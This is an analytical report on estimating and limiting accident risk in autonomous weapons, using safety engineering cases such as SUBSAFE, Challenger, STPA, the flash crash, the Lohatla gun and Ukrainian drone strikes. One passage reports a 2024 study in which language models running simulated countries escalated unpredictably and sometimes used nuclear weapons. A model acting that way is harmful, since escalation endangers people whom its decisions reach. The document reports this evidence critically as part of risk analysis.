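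An engineer estimating the chance of this accident beforehand might have given each of the five faults a probability of 1 in 100. Multiplying them gives a chance of 1 in 10 billion, which is correct only if the faults are independent. The engineer would also have had to think of a repair tag hanging over the wrong light, because this kind of estimate leaves out every combination of faults that nobody has imagined.

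In 2016, UNIDIR applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons and expected many of them to be complex and tightly coupled, or to form part of larger systems that are. Operators cannot see faults in a weapon that is out of radio contact, and if a weapon acts quickly, they have no time to correct a small fault before it becomes a large one. UNIDIR also considered software that learns from examples to be tightly coupled, because many applications consist of one large network that is mostly opaque after training.

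UNIDIR argued that the safeguards engineers usually add against possible faults can also cause accidents. Each backup adds parts that can fail or interact with the rest of the system, and people take more risks when they believe a backup will protect them. The standby order that preceded the second Patriot shootdown in 2003 fits this description. UNIDIR therefore doubted that human operators and machines would reliably back each other up.

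Safety also competes with other military aims. A commander who wants to surprise an enemy may order radio silence and so lose the ability to monitor the weapon. The same commander wants the weapon to be predictable to its own side but unpredictable to the enemy, and these aims conflict. UNIDIR thought that those who want to introduce autonomous weapons should have to show that the weapons are safe, at least under any system of international regulation. This would be hard for anything but simple weapons in narrow settings, because it would take so many trials.

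A weakness of Perrow's theory is that accidents are "inevitable in the long run" in anything with an error rate above zero, including lorries. Without a rate, a commander can't tell whether to expect the accident next month or in 500 years. The theory is more useful for identifying weapons whose accident rates will be hard to estimate. A single Harpy with one warhead has few parts that could interact in surprising ways, although the area it searches may contain many surprises. A swarm whose drones pass targets to one another is both complex and tightly coupled. UNIDIR also drew its evidence from reactors, spacecraft and autopilots, because there were hardly any autonomous weapons to study.

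Designers can loosen the coupling with the "human circuit breakers" that Scharre recommends, which help even if nobody knows how likely a fault is.

### The submarines that stopped sinking

Some organisations run dangerous machines for decades with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and their usual examples include aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These researchers believe good design and management can prevent serious accidents even with hazardous technology. People in these organisations put safety first, train constantly, worry about small faults and learn from near misses.

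The American submarine service has one of the best safety records, but on 10 April 1963 it lost the USS Thresher, which sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that at least one pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. During the boat's last overhaul, workers had used a new ultrasonic method to inspect 145 of its roughly 3,000 such joints, as many as they could without delaying the boat. About 14% of those inspected were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 joints on the boat may have been defective. The boat went to sea even though the sample was large enough to reveal the danger.

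The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, within two months. It had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. By the time Sullivan testified, it had lost only one more, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have saved the Scorpion, whereas NAVSEA, the naval command that runs the programme, says it sank for unknown reasons. In April 2026 a shipyard notice on the American military's media service (DVIDS, 2026) repeated that the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

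At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 boats since 1963, so luck can't explain the improvement. It's harder to say how much SUBSAFE contributed, because submarines also changed in many other ways, and even among uncertified boats, only one sank after 1963. But the programme directly addresses the kinds of fault that seem to have sunk the Thresher.

SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Workers must sign a record of each job on the relevant parts. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine and won't certify it without them, even if people did the work well. One office sets the technical standards, another manages the submarines and a third audits compliance, so the manager who has to deliver a submarine on time can't also relax its safety requirements. Every year, staff listen to a two-minute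 recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

Even this programme deteriorated for a while. A review in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. The Navy had set up an independent safety office in 1985 to check compliance more strictly.

Recent audits suggest that the checks still find faults, which makes the Navy more credible than if it reported none. The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy’s Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026) found that the Navy effectively oversaw this maintenance on three Virginia-class submarines between April 2023 and January 2026. In June 2023 a squadron had rated the SUBSAFE programme on one of them, the USS New Hampshire, as below standard and listed six deficiencies, two of which the crew had to correct before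 the boat could sail. The Inspector General also looked at 15 cases of non-compliance that NAVSEA's auditors had found in the office managing attack submarines, and NAVSEA had closed all but one.

### Could it work for cheap drones?

Scharre thinks it would be "effectively impossible" to apply SUBSAFE's standards to all autonomous weapons across many armed forces. Other parts of the American military don't work like the submarine service. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones, so owning a dangerous machine doesn't by itself make an organisation careful.

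A submarine costs billions of dollars and serves for decades, so it is worth keeping a signed record of every weld. The same paperwork for an attack drone that flies once could cost more than the drone. A drone that explodes also destroys much of the evidence that inspectors could collect from a submarine when it returns. A navy can keep a doubtful submarine in port, though it loses operating time. In 2026 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that attack submarines had lost more than 15,000 operational days in ten years to maintenance delays and idle time, including time in port because their certification for normal operations had lapsed. A brigade under attack can't easily ground its drones while it waits for them to be certified.

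People who work on submarines also have strong personal reasons to take care, because many designers and senior managers go to sea on each boat's trials. Nobody rides on an attack drone, and the people most at risk from its mistakes may be civilians whom its makers will never meet.

However, if 50,000 drones run the same software, engineers can spend a great deal on checking it and add little to the cost of each drone. The checks can't cover everything that happens in the field, but SUBSAFE is also limited in scope and leaves the safety of a submarine's weapons to other programmes.

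This narrow focus may be the most promising part to copy. An armed force could apply strict rules to the few parts of a drone that limit the harm it can do, such as the boundary of its search area, its timer and its limit on attacks. These parts do simple things that engineers can specify exactly. Any change to them would require a record, a new test and the agreement of an office that isn't responsible for delivery. The makers could still update the target recognition software every fortnight, since it would be outside the protected part. The strict rules would do little to make wrong attacks less likely, but they would give commanders better grounds for believing that the drone will stop when it should.

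### How organisations bend their estimates

The loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986 made the submarine review more urgent. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher probabilities and the managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

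The managers could not have got their figure of 1 in 100,000 from the flight record. Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle mission. By the rule of three, the 24 successful flights before it showed only that the chance of a loss was below about 1 in 8. Supporting the managers' figure would have taken 300,000 successful flights. By the time the Shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of at least two losses in that many missions would have been about one in a million.

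Scharre takes this as a sign that organisations influence how people judge risk. He considers whether the engineers simply knew more, but replies that in an organisation that worked properly, their knowledge would have reached the managers. Risk estimates can fall as they pass up an organisation even if nobody lies. For example, a manager who needs to keep to a launch schedule may ask for more evidence for an alarming figure than for a reassuring one.

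The same thing could happen with weapons. In *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Gregorian and Yoo (2021), two serving officers studying at MIT, drew on interviews with people who manage risk in American defence programmes. They found that the probability in a risk assessment could be entirely subjective, depending on the programme. When a new component had no reliability data, managers had to make up a figure. In a risk matrix, a made-up figure looks the same as one from 30,000 trials.

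A reviewer who is given a probability of an accident can also ask for the number of trials behind it. If the figure is "below 1 in 10,000", the reviewer should ask who counted the errors, in what conditions, and with which version of the software. It would also help to get separate estimates from the engineers and their managers, and to treat a large gap between the two as a warning.

### Looking for dangerous commands

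Some engineers think that safety analysts should spend less effort on probabilities. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that failure probabilities don't suit software or people, because neither fails at random as a mechanical part does. She also thinks that the traditional methods miss many accidents because analysts look for parts that might break. In one of her examples, no part broke and the pilot followed instructions, but a Navy aircraft fired a live missile during a planned test. The pilot had aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as the test required. The software could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed, and it fired a live one because an antenna was in the dummy's way.

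Her objection to probabilities goes a little too far. Software can have a meaningful error rate in a particular environment because the inputs it receives there vary by chance, though that rate won't apply elsewhere. But her example shows that an analyst could have reliable failure rates for every part of an aircraft and still fail to predict the accident.

Her alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the commands passed down and the information sent back. For each command, they ask whether giving it, failing to give it, giving it at the wrong time or stopping it too soon could lead to a hazard. Any case that could is called an *unsafe control action*. Finally, they look for circumstances in which these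 actions could occur.

The US Missile Defense Agency used this method to assess its missile defences before deployment. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, explained it with a fictional interceptor system. Its radar tracks incoming missiles, and an operator gives a "weapons free" order when the system may fire. If the fire control computer has at least one active track, it sends a "fire enable" command to the launch station, which can then accept instructions to launch. The hazard is a launch that nobody intended. Pereira and colleagues examined the "fire enable" command in this way:

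| How the command could go wrong | Could it contribute to an unintended launch? |
|---|---|
| The computer doesn't send it | No, although the system may fail to stop a real missile |
| The computer sends it when it shouldn't | Yes, because the launch station can then proceed towards a launch |
| It arrives too late | No, it only delays a launch |
| It arrives too early, or out of order with "fire disable" | Yes, because the station may be ready to fire when it shouldn't be |
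| It stops too soon | Doesn't apply, because it is a single command |

The analysts then looked for ways the computer could send the command wrongly. The design required an active track, but the documents didn't make clear what counted as active, so the analysts asked the developers. Operators could choose among three rules for declaring a track inactive: after a period without radar contact, after the predicted time of impact, or after a confirmed interception. They could also switch off all three. Old tracks would then remain active indefinitely, and if an operator gave the "weapons free" order by mistake, the computer would enable firing with no missile in the sky.

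An accident could also happen during routine tests, in which a simulator took the place of a real interceptor. The launch station reported which of the two was connected, but the report took a moment to arrive, and in that time the computer could send a test command to a live launcher. Leveson adds a third case, in which the computer enables firing, then receives information that the target is friendly and sends "fire disable". The two commands travel by different channels. If the enable command is delayed and arrives second, the launcher remains ready to fire at a friendly object.

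In the first two cases every component works as its designers intended, so testing each component separately would not reveal the problem. Engineers could fix all three problems without knowing how likely they are. The software could prevent operators from switching off every rule, the launch station could reject commands until it has confirmed what is connected, and each command could carry a number so that the station ignores old commands that arrive late. The third problem could easily occur in a supervised drone, where a poor radio link might deliver a command to stop before an earlier command to resume.

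STPA is also useful after an accident. An MIT thesis, *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* (2013), applied the accident model behind STPA to the Patriot's shootdown of the British Tornado.

### What STPA leaves open

The method has a clear stopping point: analysts finish when they have examined every command in the diagram. But the diagram may be wrong. Pereira and colleagues discovered the problem with old tracks only because they interviewed the developers. If an analyst leaves out an informal habit, such as a crew sharing passwords, examining the remaining commands carefully will not reveal it.

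STPA also produces a list of dangerous situations, but it doesn't estimate how often each will arise. A programme with money to fix only ten of 60 problems still has to choose among them. Gregorian and Yoo propose ranking the problems by how well existing safeguards deal with them. A design change that removes the problem scores best, followed by a device that detects it and responds, and then training. This is less arbitrary than inventing a probability, but it doesn't account for frequency, so a poorly safeguarded problem that arises once a century could rank above a better safeguarded one that arises every day.

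For the same reason, STPA can't determine whether an autonomous weapon will kill fewer people than a semi-autonomous one. It can show that removing the operator's approval removes a check on a particular command, and that keeping it adds ways for the command to arrive late. Weighing these two risks still requires at least rough numbers.

Much of the evidence for Leveson's method comes from people who developed or use it. Leveson writes that evaluations have shown her tools to be much more powerful than the older ones, and Gregorian and Yoo wrote their thesis under her supervision. The interceptor example is persuasive, but it doesn't show how many problems the analysts missed.

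Software that learns to recognise targets poses the greatest difficulty. An analyst studying an autonomous drone would soon list "the drone attacks when the object is an ambulance" as an unsafe control action. The analyst could then trace how conventional software might reach that decision, but may find no rule to trace in a large trained network, and can't list which ambulances it will mistake for army lorries. Leveson would keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether because she thinks engineers can't establish enough trust in it. For a conventionally armed drone, the analysis could at least lead to a requirement for a safeguard that can prevent the attack without relying on the recognition software, such as a no-fire zone around every known hospital, though the zone wouldn't protect an ambulance on the road.

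## How much harm one failure could do

Even a reliable estimate of how often a weapon fails doesn't show how many weapons might fail at once. Suppose an army sends 100 autonomous weapons on a mission. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and a failing weapon makes four wrong attacks. The average number of wrong attacks per mission is:

100 × 1/1,000 × 4 = 0.4

This average is the same whether the weapons fail separately or all together, but the possible outcomes are very different:

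| Wrong attacks in one mission | Chance if weapons fail independently | Chance if one fault affects all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 12 or more | 0.015% | 0.1% (always 400) |

If the weapons fail independently, about one mission in ten goes wrong, and usually only one weapon is at fault. If they share a single fault, one mission in 1,000 goes wrong on average, but in that mission the weapons make 400 wrong attacks.

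The average also leaves out what the army can learn from a failure. If failures are independent, the army will more likely than not see one within seven missions, and can then ground the fleet after four wrong attacks and look for the cause. With a shared fault, it may get no warning before the mission with 400 wrong attacks. So if investigators can fix the faults they find, shared faults will probably do more harm on average too.

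A real fleet would have both separate and common-cause failures. Reliability engineers call the share of failures that come from a common cause the beta factor. If it is 10%, then on each mission every weapon has a 9 in 10,000 chance of failing alone, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 100 fail together. The average is still 0.4 wrong attacks per mission. If engineers then eliminated every separate failure, the average would drop by 90%, but the chance of at least one mission with 400 wrong attacks in 1,000 missions would still be nearly 10%. A programme could therefore report a large improvement in reliability even though the worst case was as likely as before.

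### What makes weapons fail together

On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line. Scharre writes that testers hadn't discovered how the software would react to the crossing, and that the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The jets all had the same flaw and crossed the line together, so they all failed at once. If they had crossed on different days, the first failure could have warned the other pilots.

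Fog along a whole front or jamming of satellite navigation across a region might trigger the flaw in many autonomous weapons at once. If only an unusual type of tractor triggers it, the weapons will probably fail one at a time, even if thousands run the same software. The figure of 400 is therefore an upper limit on the harm the fleet could do, and identical software won't always lead to that much.

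A software update can put a new flaw into every weapon overnight. An enemy who breaks into the weapons' software can choose when they fail, perhaps waiting until most of them are in the air. Scharre calls the result "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on friendly forces. An intruder doesn't act at random, so the fleet's past failure rate would be of little use in estimating this risk.

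### Whether people fail together

Scharre expects people to be more resistant to mass failure than autonomous weapons because people differ from one another. Suppose 100 operators receive the same false intelligence, and each has an independent 10% chance of doubting it. The chance that nobody doubts it is about 1 in 38,000, and on average ten operators will hold their fire. But the other 90 will attack unless a warning reaches them in time. The operators' doubts also may not be independent. If one instructor taught all 100 that such intelligence is always right, far fewer than ten may doubt it.

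The Patriot crews of 2003 had that kind of training, yet they shot down only two friendly aircraft. Most crews may have caught the system's errors, or the errors may have been rare, but the record doesn't show which.

An experiment on programmers gives more direct evidence. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities work separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Most versions were very reliable, but across a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than chance would explain. Programmers who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult.

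How much harm an error can do also depends on the kind of information people share. An outdated database entry, like the one that reportedly led to the strike on the school in Minab, can mislead everyone who relies on it, but only about one building. A false general rule, such as an order to treat every vehicle on a certain road as hostile, can cause hundreds of wrong attacks.

Scharre's claim therefore holds in a weaker form. Identical programs that receive identical data will normally make the same mistake every time, whereas some people will notice a problem or hesitate. But this advantage of human operators shrinks if they all approve targets based on a label from the same software.

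### The flash crash

A fleet's ammunition limits how many wrong attacks it can make, but not how other people and machines react. The best-known example of automated systems making each other's behaviour worse is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes.

At 2.32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the regulators' explanation that the company's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next, and if they exchanged 20,000, it would try to sell 1,800. The early sales increased trading, which made the algorithm sell faster.

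The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that the algorithm had no price limit, so it kept selling as prices fell. Some high-speed trading firms' programs then left the market, which drove prices down further. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. FIA, a futures industry trade association, explains that such a pause lets new orders come in to match waiting sell orders.

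Prices steadied after the pause and began to recover, although the fund's algorithm went on selling until 2.51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim. The pause worked without anyone correcting the algorithm. This is encouraging for weapons designers because it suggests that a halt can limit damage before anybody understands the cause. The SEC, the American stock market regulator, later worked with exchanges to introduce pauses for individual shares.

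The cause of the crash is still disputed. Scharre notes that outside researchers challenged the regulators' account and that in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. If the prosecutors were right, the trader deliberately exploited the way other traders' algorithms behaved, as an enemy might exploit the way an autonomous weapon behaves.

The comparison with war does not extend to the market's recovery. An exchange can halt all trading at once, but an army can halt only its own weapons, and if the enemy is really attacking, even a short halt could lead to the loss of a ship. During the pause in 2010, low prices also gave buyers a reason to return, while an enemy that has just lost a radar station may want to retaliate. Exchanges can also cancel mistaken trades afterwards, which an army cannot do with a mistaken strike.

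### When a wrong attack starts a fight

Suppose two rival countries have autonomous drones patrolling the same strait, and each drone is allowed to fire back if attacked. One drone, which carries four missiles, mistakes a flare for an incoming missile and fires at one of the other country's drones. That drone returns fire, as designed, and nearby drones on both sides join in. Only the first drone has malfunctioned, but the damage is no longer limited to what its four missiles can do.

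Something similar happened between two American units in 2003, when an F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery and destroyed its radar. According to Scharre, the radar had locked on to the jet first. The exchange went no further. Enemies would find it harder to establish that the first move was a mistake. Scharre points out that in 1983 Soviet officers could have used the hotline to ask whether the United States had really launched missiles, but would have had little reason to believe a denial.

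Accidents don't always lead to escalation. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in July 1988, Iran didn't widen the war, and it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution later that month. Its leaders had time to decide how to respond. The danger of escalation is greatest when weapons respond before any leader knows of the accident.

Wargames offer some evidence about this danger. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a game about a future conflict in East Asia. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and some changed the level of autonomy to signal their resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The game illustrates how this might happen, but a single game isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

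Each simulation in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, used one language model to run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, with no human players. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. These models are several generations old. They were also choosing national policies rather than targets for a drone, so the study is better evidence against letting a language model manage a crisis than against autonomous missile defence.

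### The gun at Lohatla

No publicly known accident has involved a whole fleet of autonomous weapons attacking the wrong targets, though few such fleets have existed. The incidents people cite are smaller, and some weren't accidents.

On 12 October 2007, a computerised anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. It was one of eight twin-barrelled 35mm guns in a line, 20 metres apart. Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota, in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, said another battery had completed the same exercise two days earlier and all eight of its guns had fired successfully.

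According to Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008), technicians had just repaired the gun when it swung 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) puts the burst at an eighth of a second. An earlier article, *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (Mail & Guardian, 2007), described hundreds of shells and an officer who tried in vain to stop the gun as it emptied its magazine. If the burst lasted two seconds or less, the gun had probably stopped firing before anybody could have reached it. Eight shells were enough to kill nine people because the soldiers were so close together.

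ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported soon afterwards that the defence force was checking for a software glitch. In January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in the connection between the gun's hand-drive selector and the gearbox that turns it. The board and the police ruled out software and negligence. But Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, said he was sure there had been negligence and that his information suggested the gun's end-stops, which prevent it from turning outside a set arc, were missing. Both explanations could be right, since a part may have broken and missing end-stops may have let the gun swing towards the soldiers.

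The deaths were clearly an accident. The official finding gives no reason to think that a computer chose the soldiers as targets, so the case offers little evidence about target recognition. It shows that mechanical parts can share a fault. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country. The minister said the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa about this. After the accident, the defence force stopped firing all its 35mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to an official reply published by People's Assembly, a website that monitors South Africa's parliament.

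### The test near Bakhmut

The evidence for the Ukrainian swarm attack near Bakhmut comes mainly from Kokhanovskyy, whose company supplied the technology. He disclosed the attack in June 2026, about two years after it happened. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that his quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked any target they found in a set area. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* adds that the attack destroyed a lorry.

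ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the attack as the manufacturer's claim. There is no public recording of what the drones detected, and nobody has reported how many of the ten found a target. Kokhanovskyy described it as a test that Ukraine never put into wider use, according to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026). A Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

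If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones did what their operators intended, which was to kill whoever was in the area. This is evidence that such weapons can kill, but not that operators lose control of them. It also doesn't show that the drones can tell soldiers from civilians, since their instructions were to attack anything they found.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

More evidence is available about the Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. They said the drone flew in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals. Drones of this type had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside them, investigators found small Nvidia computers holding images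 of the terrain and code indicating which kinds of target the drones had been trained to recognise.

The code is the strongest evidence that the drones chose targets, because a missile that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two such drones, and the reporters photographed the computers. The published article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The deaths are well established, but the claim that this drone was autonomous rests on the findings of one side in the war.

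The investigators believe that an operator sends such a drone towards a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks a target there, such as a propane tank. If the operator chose that particular station, the drone might count as semi-autonomous under the American definition, depending on whether the tanks were a "specific target group".

CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached the tanks, scattering fragments. A 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, died. The drone's operators attacked deliberately but almost certainly didn't intend the crash. They may not have meant to kill these three people, though anyone who attacks a city petrol station can expect to kill someone. The immediate cause of the deaths was apparently poor navigation, so better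 target recognition wouldn't have prevented them. A pilot with a working video link might have steered over the wall, though pilots also crash drones.

The drones also show how easily an armed force could build a large fleet with a shared weakness. The computers cost a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia's computer isn't sold in Russia but is available through resellers (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The Ukrainian officials said the computer from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no encryption. An opponent who can study a captured drone's code might find a decoy that works against every drone with the same software.

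Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine has been testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. As of late August, nobody had reported any deaths from those tests.

### Limiting the worst case

An army that can't estimate the chance of a shared failure can still limit the harm from one. The following table applies different limits to the fleet of 100 weapons with four missiles each:

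| Limit | Most wrong attacks from one shared flaw | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | |
| Two missiles on each weapon | 200 | Each flight can destroy fewer real targets |
| 25 weapons in the air at a time | 100 | Crews must notice the flaw before launching the next group |
| New software on ten weapons first | 40 | It only helps with flaws that come from the update and show up early |
| Two different programs, each on half the fleet | 200 | Both programs may have the same flaw |

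The army can combine limits. If it has 25 weapons in the air with two missiles each, a shared flaw can cause at most 50 wrong attacks before the crews can stop them. Shorter flights also help if the weapons would otherwise make their attacks over several hours. Smaller, separate search areas can keep a local condition, such as smoke from a burning town, from affecting the whole fleet.

Staggered updates are probably the cheapest of these measures, but they also delay repairs. If an update corrects a dangerous flaw, installing it on 10 weapons first leaves the other 90 with the flaw. The army could ground those 90 while it tests the update, if it can spare them. Staggering also gives little protection if the army tests the new version in July and the flaw appears only in winter.

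Varied software doesn't reduce the average number of wrong attacks. If each program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, using two programs replaces one chance of 400 wrong attacks with two chances of 200. The benefit is that half the fleet may keep working when one program fails. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that separate teams will still make some of the same mistakes. Two recognition programs trained on the same pictures could share even more mistakes, so the developers would also need different pictures. Testers would have twice as much work.

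A shut-off is useful only if the failure doesn't disable it as well. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the 2011 tsunami knocked out 12 of 13 backup generators. Scharre explains that the generators stood in low-lying areas behind 30-foot walls, and the waves were more than 40 feet high. Similarly, if three stop commands all run on a drone's main computer, they could all be lost if that computer failed or an enemy took control of it. A timer with its own battery, which disconnects the weapon's firing circuit after half an hour, would still work.

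The end-stops on the South African gun are an even simpler example, because they physically limit how far the gun can turn. According to Young, they would also have disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. But such a limit has to be in place when the gun is loaded, so crews need to check it before every firing.

These measures give much less protection against escalation, because a single wrong shot at a rival's warship might start a fight. During a crisis, a navy could send its patrol drones out unarmed, or require a person to approve every shot, even in self-defence. It would probably lose some drones as a result, but the drones carry no crew.

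## How to compare an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon before deployment

A navy that makes its patrol drones wait for approval during a crisis loses some drones but lowers the risk of starting a war. Someone has to judge whether that exchange is worthwhile, as with every autonomous weapon that could have a semi-autonomous version. American, British and Japanese rules don't require anyone to compare the two versions. Researchers and officers have published several methods for grading the risk of autonomous weapons, and each provides part of what a comparison needs.

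### Scoring a weapon's features

Five German researchers tried to express the risk of any weapon as a single number. Three of them worked in, or had links to, universities and peace research institutes, and two worked at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin. Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems*, give a weapon between 1 and 10 points for each of 14 characteristics, in five groups:

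- Movement: its range, its speed and how long it can operate without maintenance.
- Armament: the reach of its weapons, the radius within which they kill, and how many attacks it can make before rearming.
- Human control: how much a person still does.
- Information processing: how much of its surroundings its sensors cover, how many kinds of sensor it has, how well it navigates, and how well it tells targets apart.
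- Openness to hacking: how far away an attacker can reach its communications, how narrowly its signals are aimed, and how good its encryption is.

On the scale for human control, a remotely piloted aircraft with a full cockpit gets 1 point. A weapon that recognises targets but leaves a person to choose and attack them gets 5. One that does everything itself unless a person vetoes it gets 8, and one that nobody can influence gets 10.

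The formula adds up all 14 scores, then counts three of them again to give autonomy more weight:

total = all 14 scores + human control + navigation + ability to tell targets apart

The maximum is 170. Dickow and colleagues suggest that governments take a closer look at any weapon that reaches half of that, a threshold they call "as simple as it is arbitrary". They scored 11 cases, including these:

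| System | Points for human control | Total | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous combat aircraft (hypothetical) | 8 | 107 | 62.9% |
| Eurofighter, with a pilot on board | 1 | 83 | 48.8% |
| Harpy | 9 | 80 | 47.1% |
| MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone | 2 | 72 | 42.4% |
| Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots at missiles | 9 | 61 | 35.9% |
| Anti-personnel mine | 10 | 42 | 24.7% |

Only three cases passed the threshold, and all three were hypothetical. Many of the scores are estimates, because armed forces keep the details secret.

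The method makes people describe different weapons in the same terms, but it doesn't measure how likely each weapon is to attack the wrong target. In a footnote, Dickow and colleagues consider adding a score for the hours that engineers spent finding faults, but note that this wouldn't be enough by itself because a more complex weapon needs more testing.

Because the score doesn't include a measure of likelihood, it can rate a weapon as riskier for being better at recognizing targets. A weapon that attacks anything gets 1 point for telling targets apart, and one that distinguishes friend from foe gets 4. The formula counts these points twice, so the more discriminating weapon's total is six points higher. The mine has the lowest total partly because it can't distinguish a soldier from a child, and Dickow and colleagues say that its low score doesn't make it harmless. They wanted to help governments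 agree on a limit to combined autonomy and military power. Giving a more capable weapon a higher score makes sense for that purpose, but much less sense for a commander who wants to avoid accidents.

The method also gives little information about the value of human approval. If designers changed the Harpy so that a person had to choose each target, its score for human control might fall from 9 to 5. Its total would drop by eight points to 72, the same as the Reaper's. That drop doesn't show how many lives the change would save, because the formula leaves out where the weapon flies and how attentive the operator is.

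### Borrowing from climate science

Climate scientists also have to judge risks that depend heavily on local conditions. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapted a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. It divides risk into four parts. For an armed drone near a village, they might look like this:

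- Hazard: the drone's missiles, its range, and the faults in its software.
- Exposure: the villagers, soldiers and power lines within its reach. (This is broader than a single occasion on which the drone could mistake something for a target.)
- Vulnerability: whatever makes them easier to harm, such as having no warning or being unable to leave.
- Response: measures that reduce the risk, such as a boundary on the drone's search area, a remote shut-off or an outside audit.

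These parts can make each other worse. For example, political pressure might cut testing short, so nobody discovers what the drone does when it loses its link. Blanchard and colleagues also count risks from regulation itself, including losing a useful weapon because the rules are too strict.

Assessors then place the weapon in a matrix. Blanchard and colleagues offer this one as an illustration:

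| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

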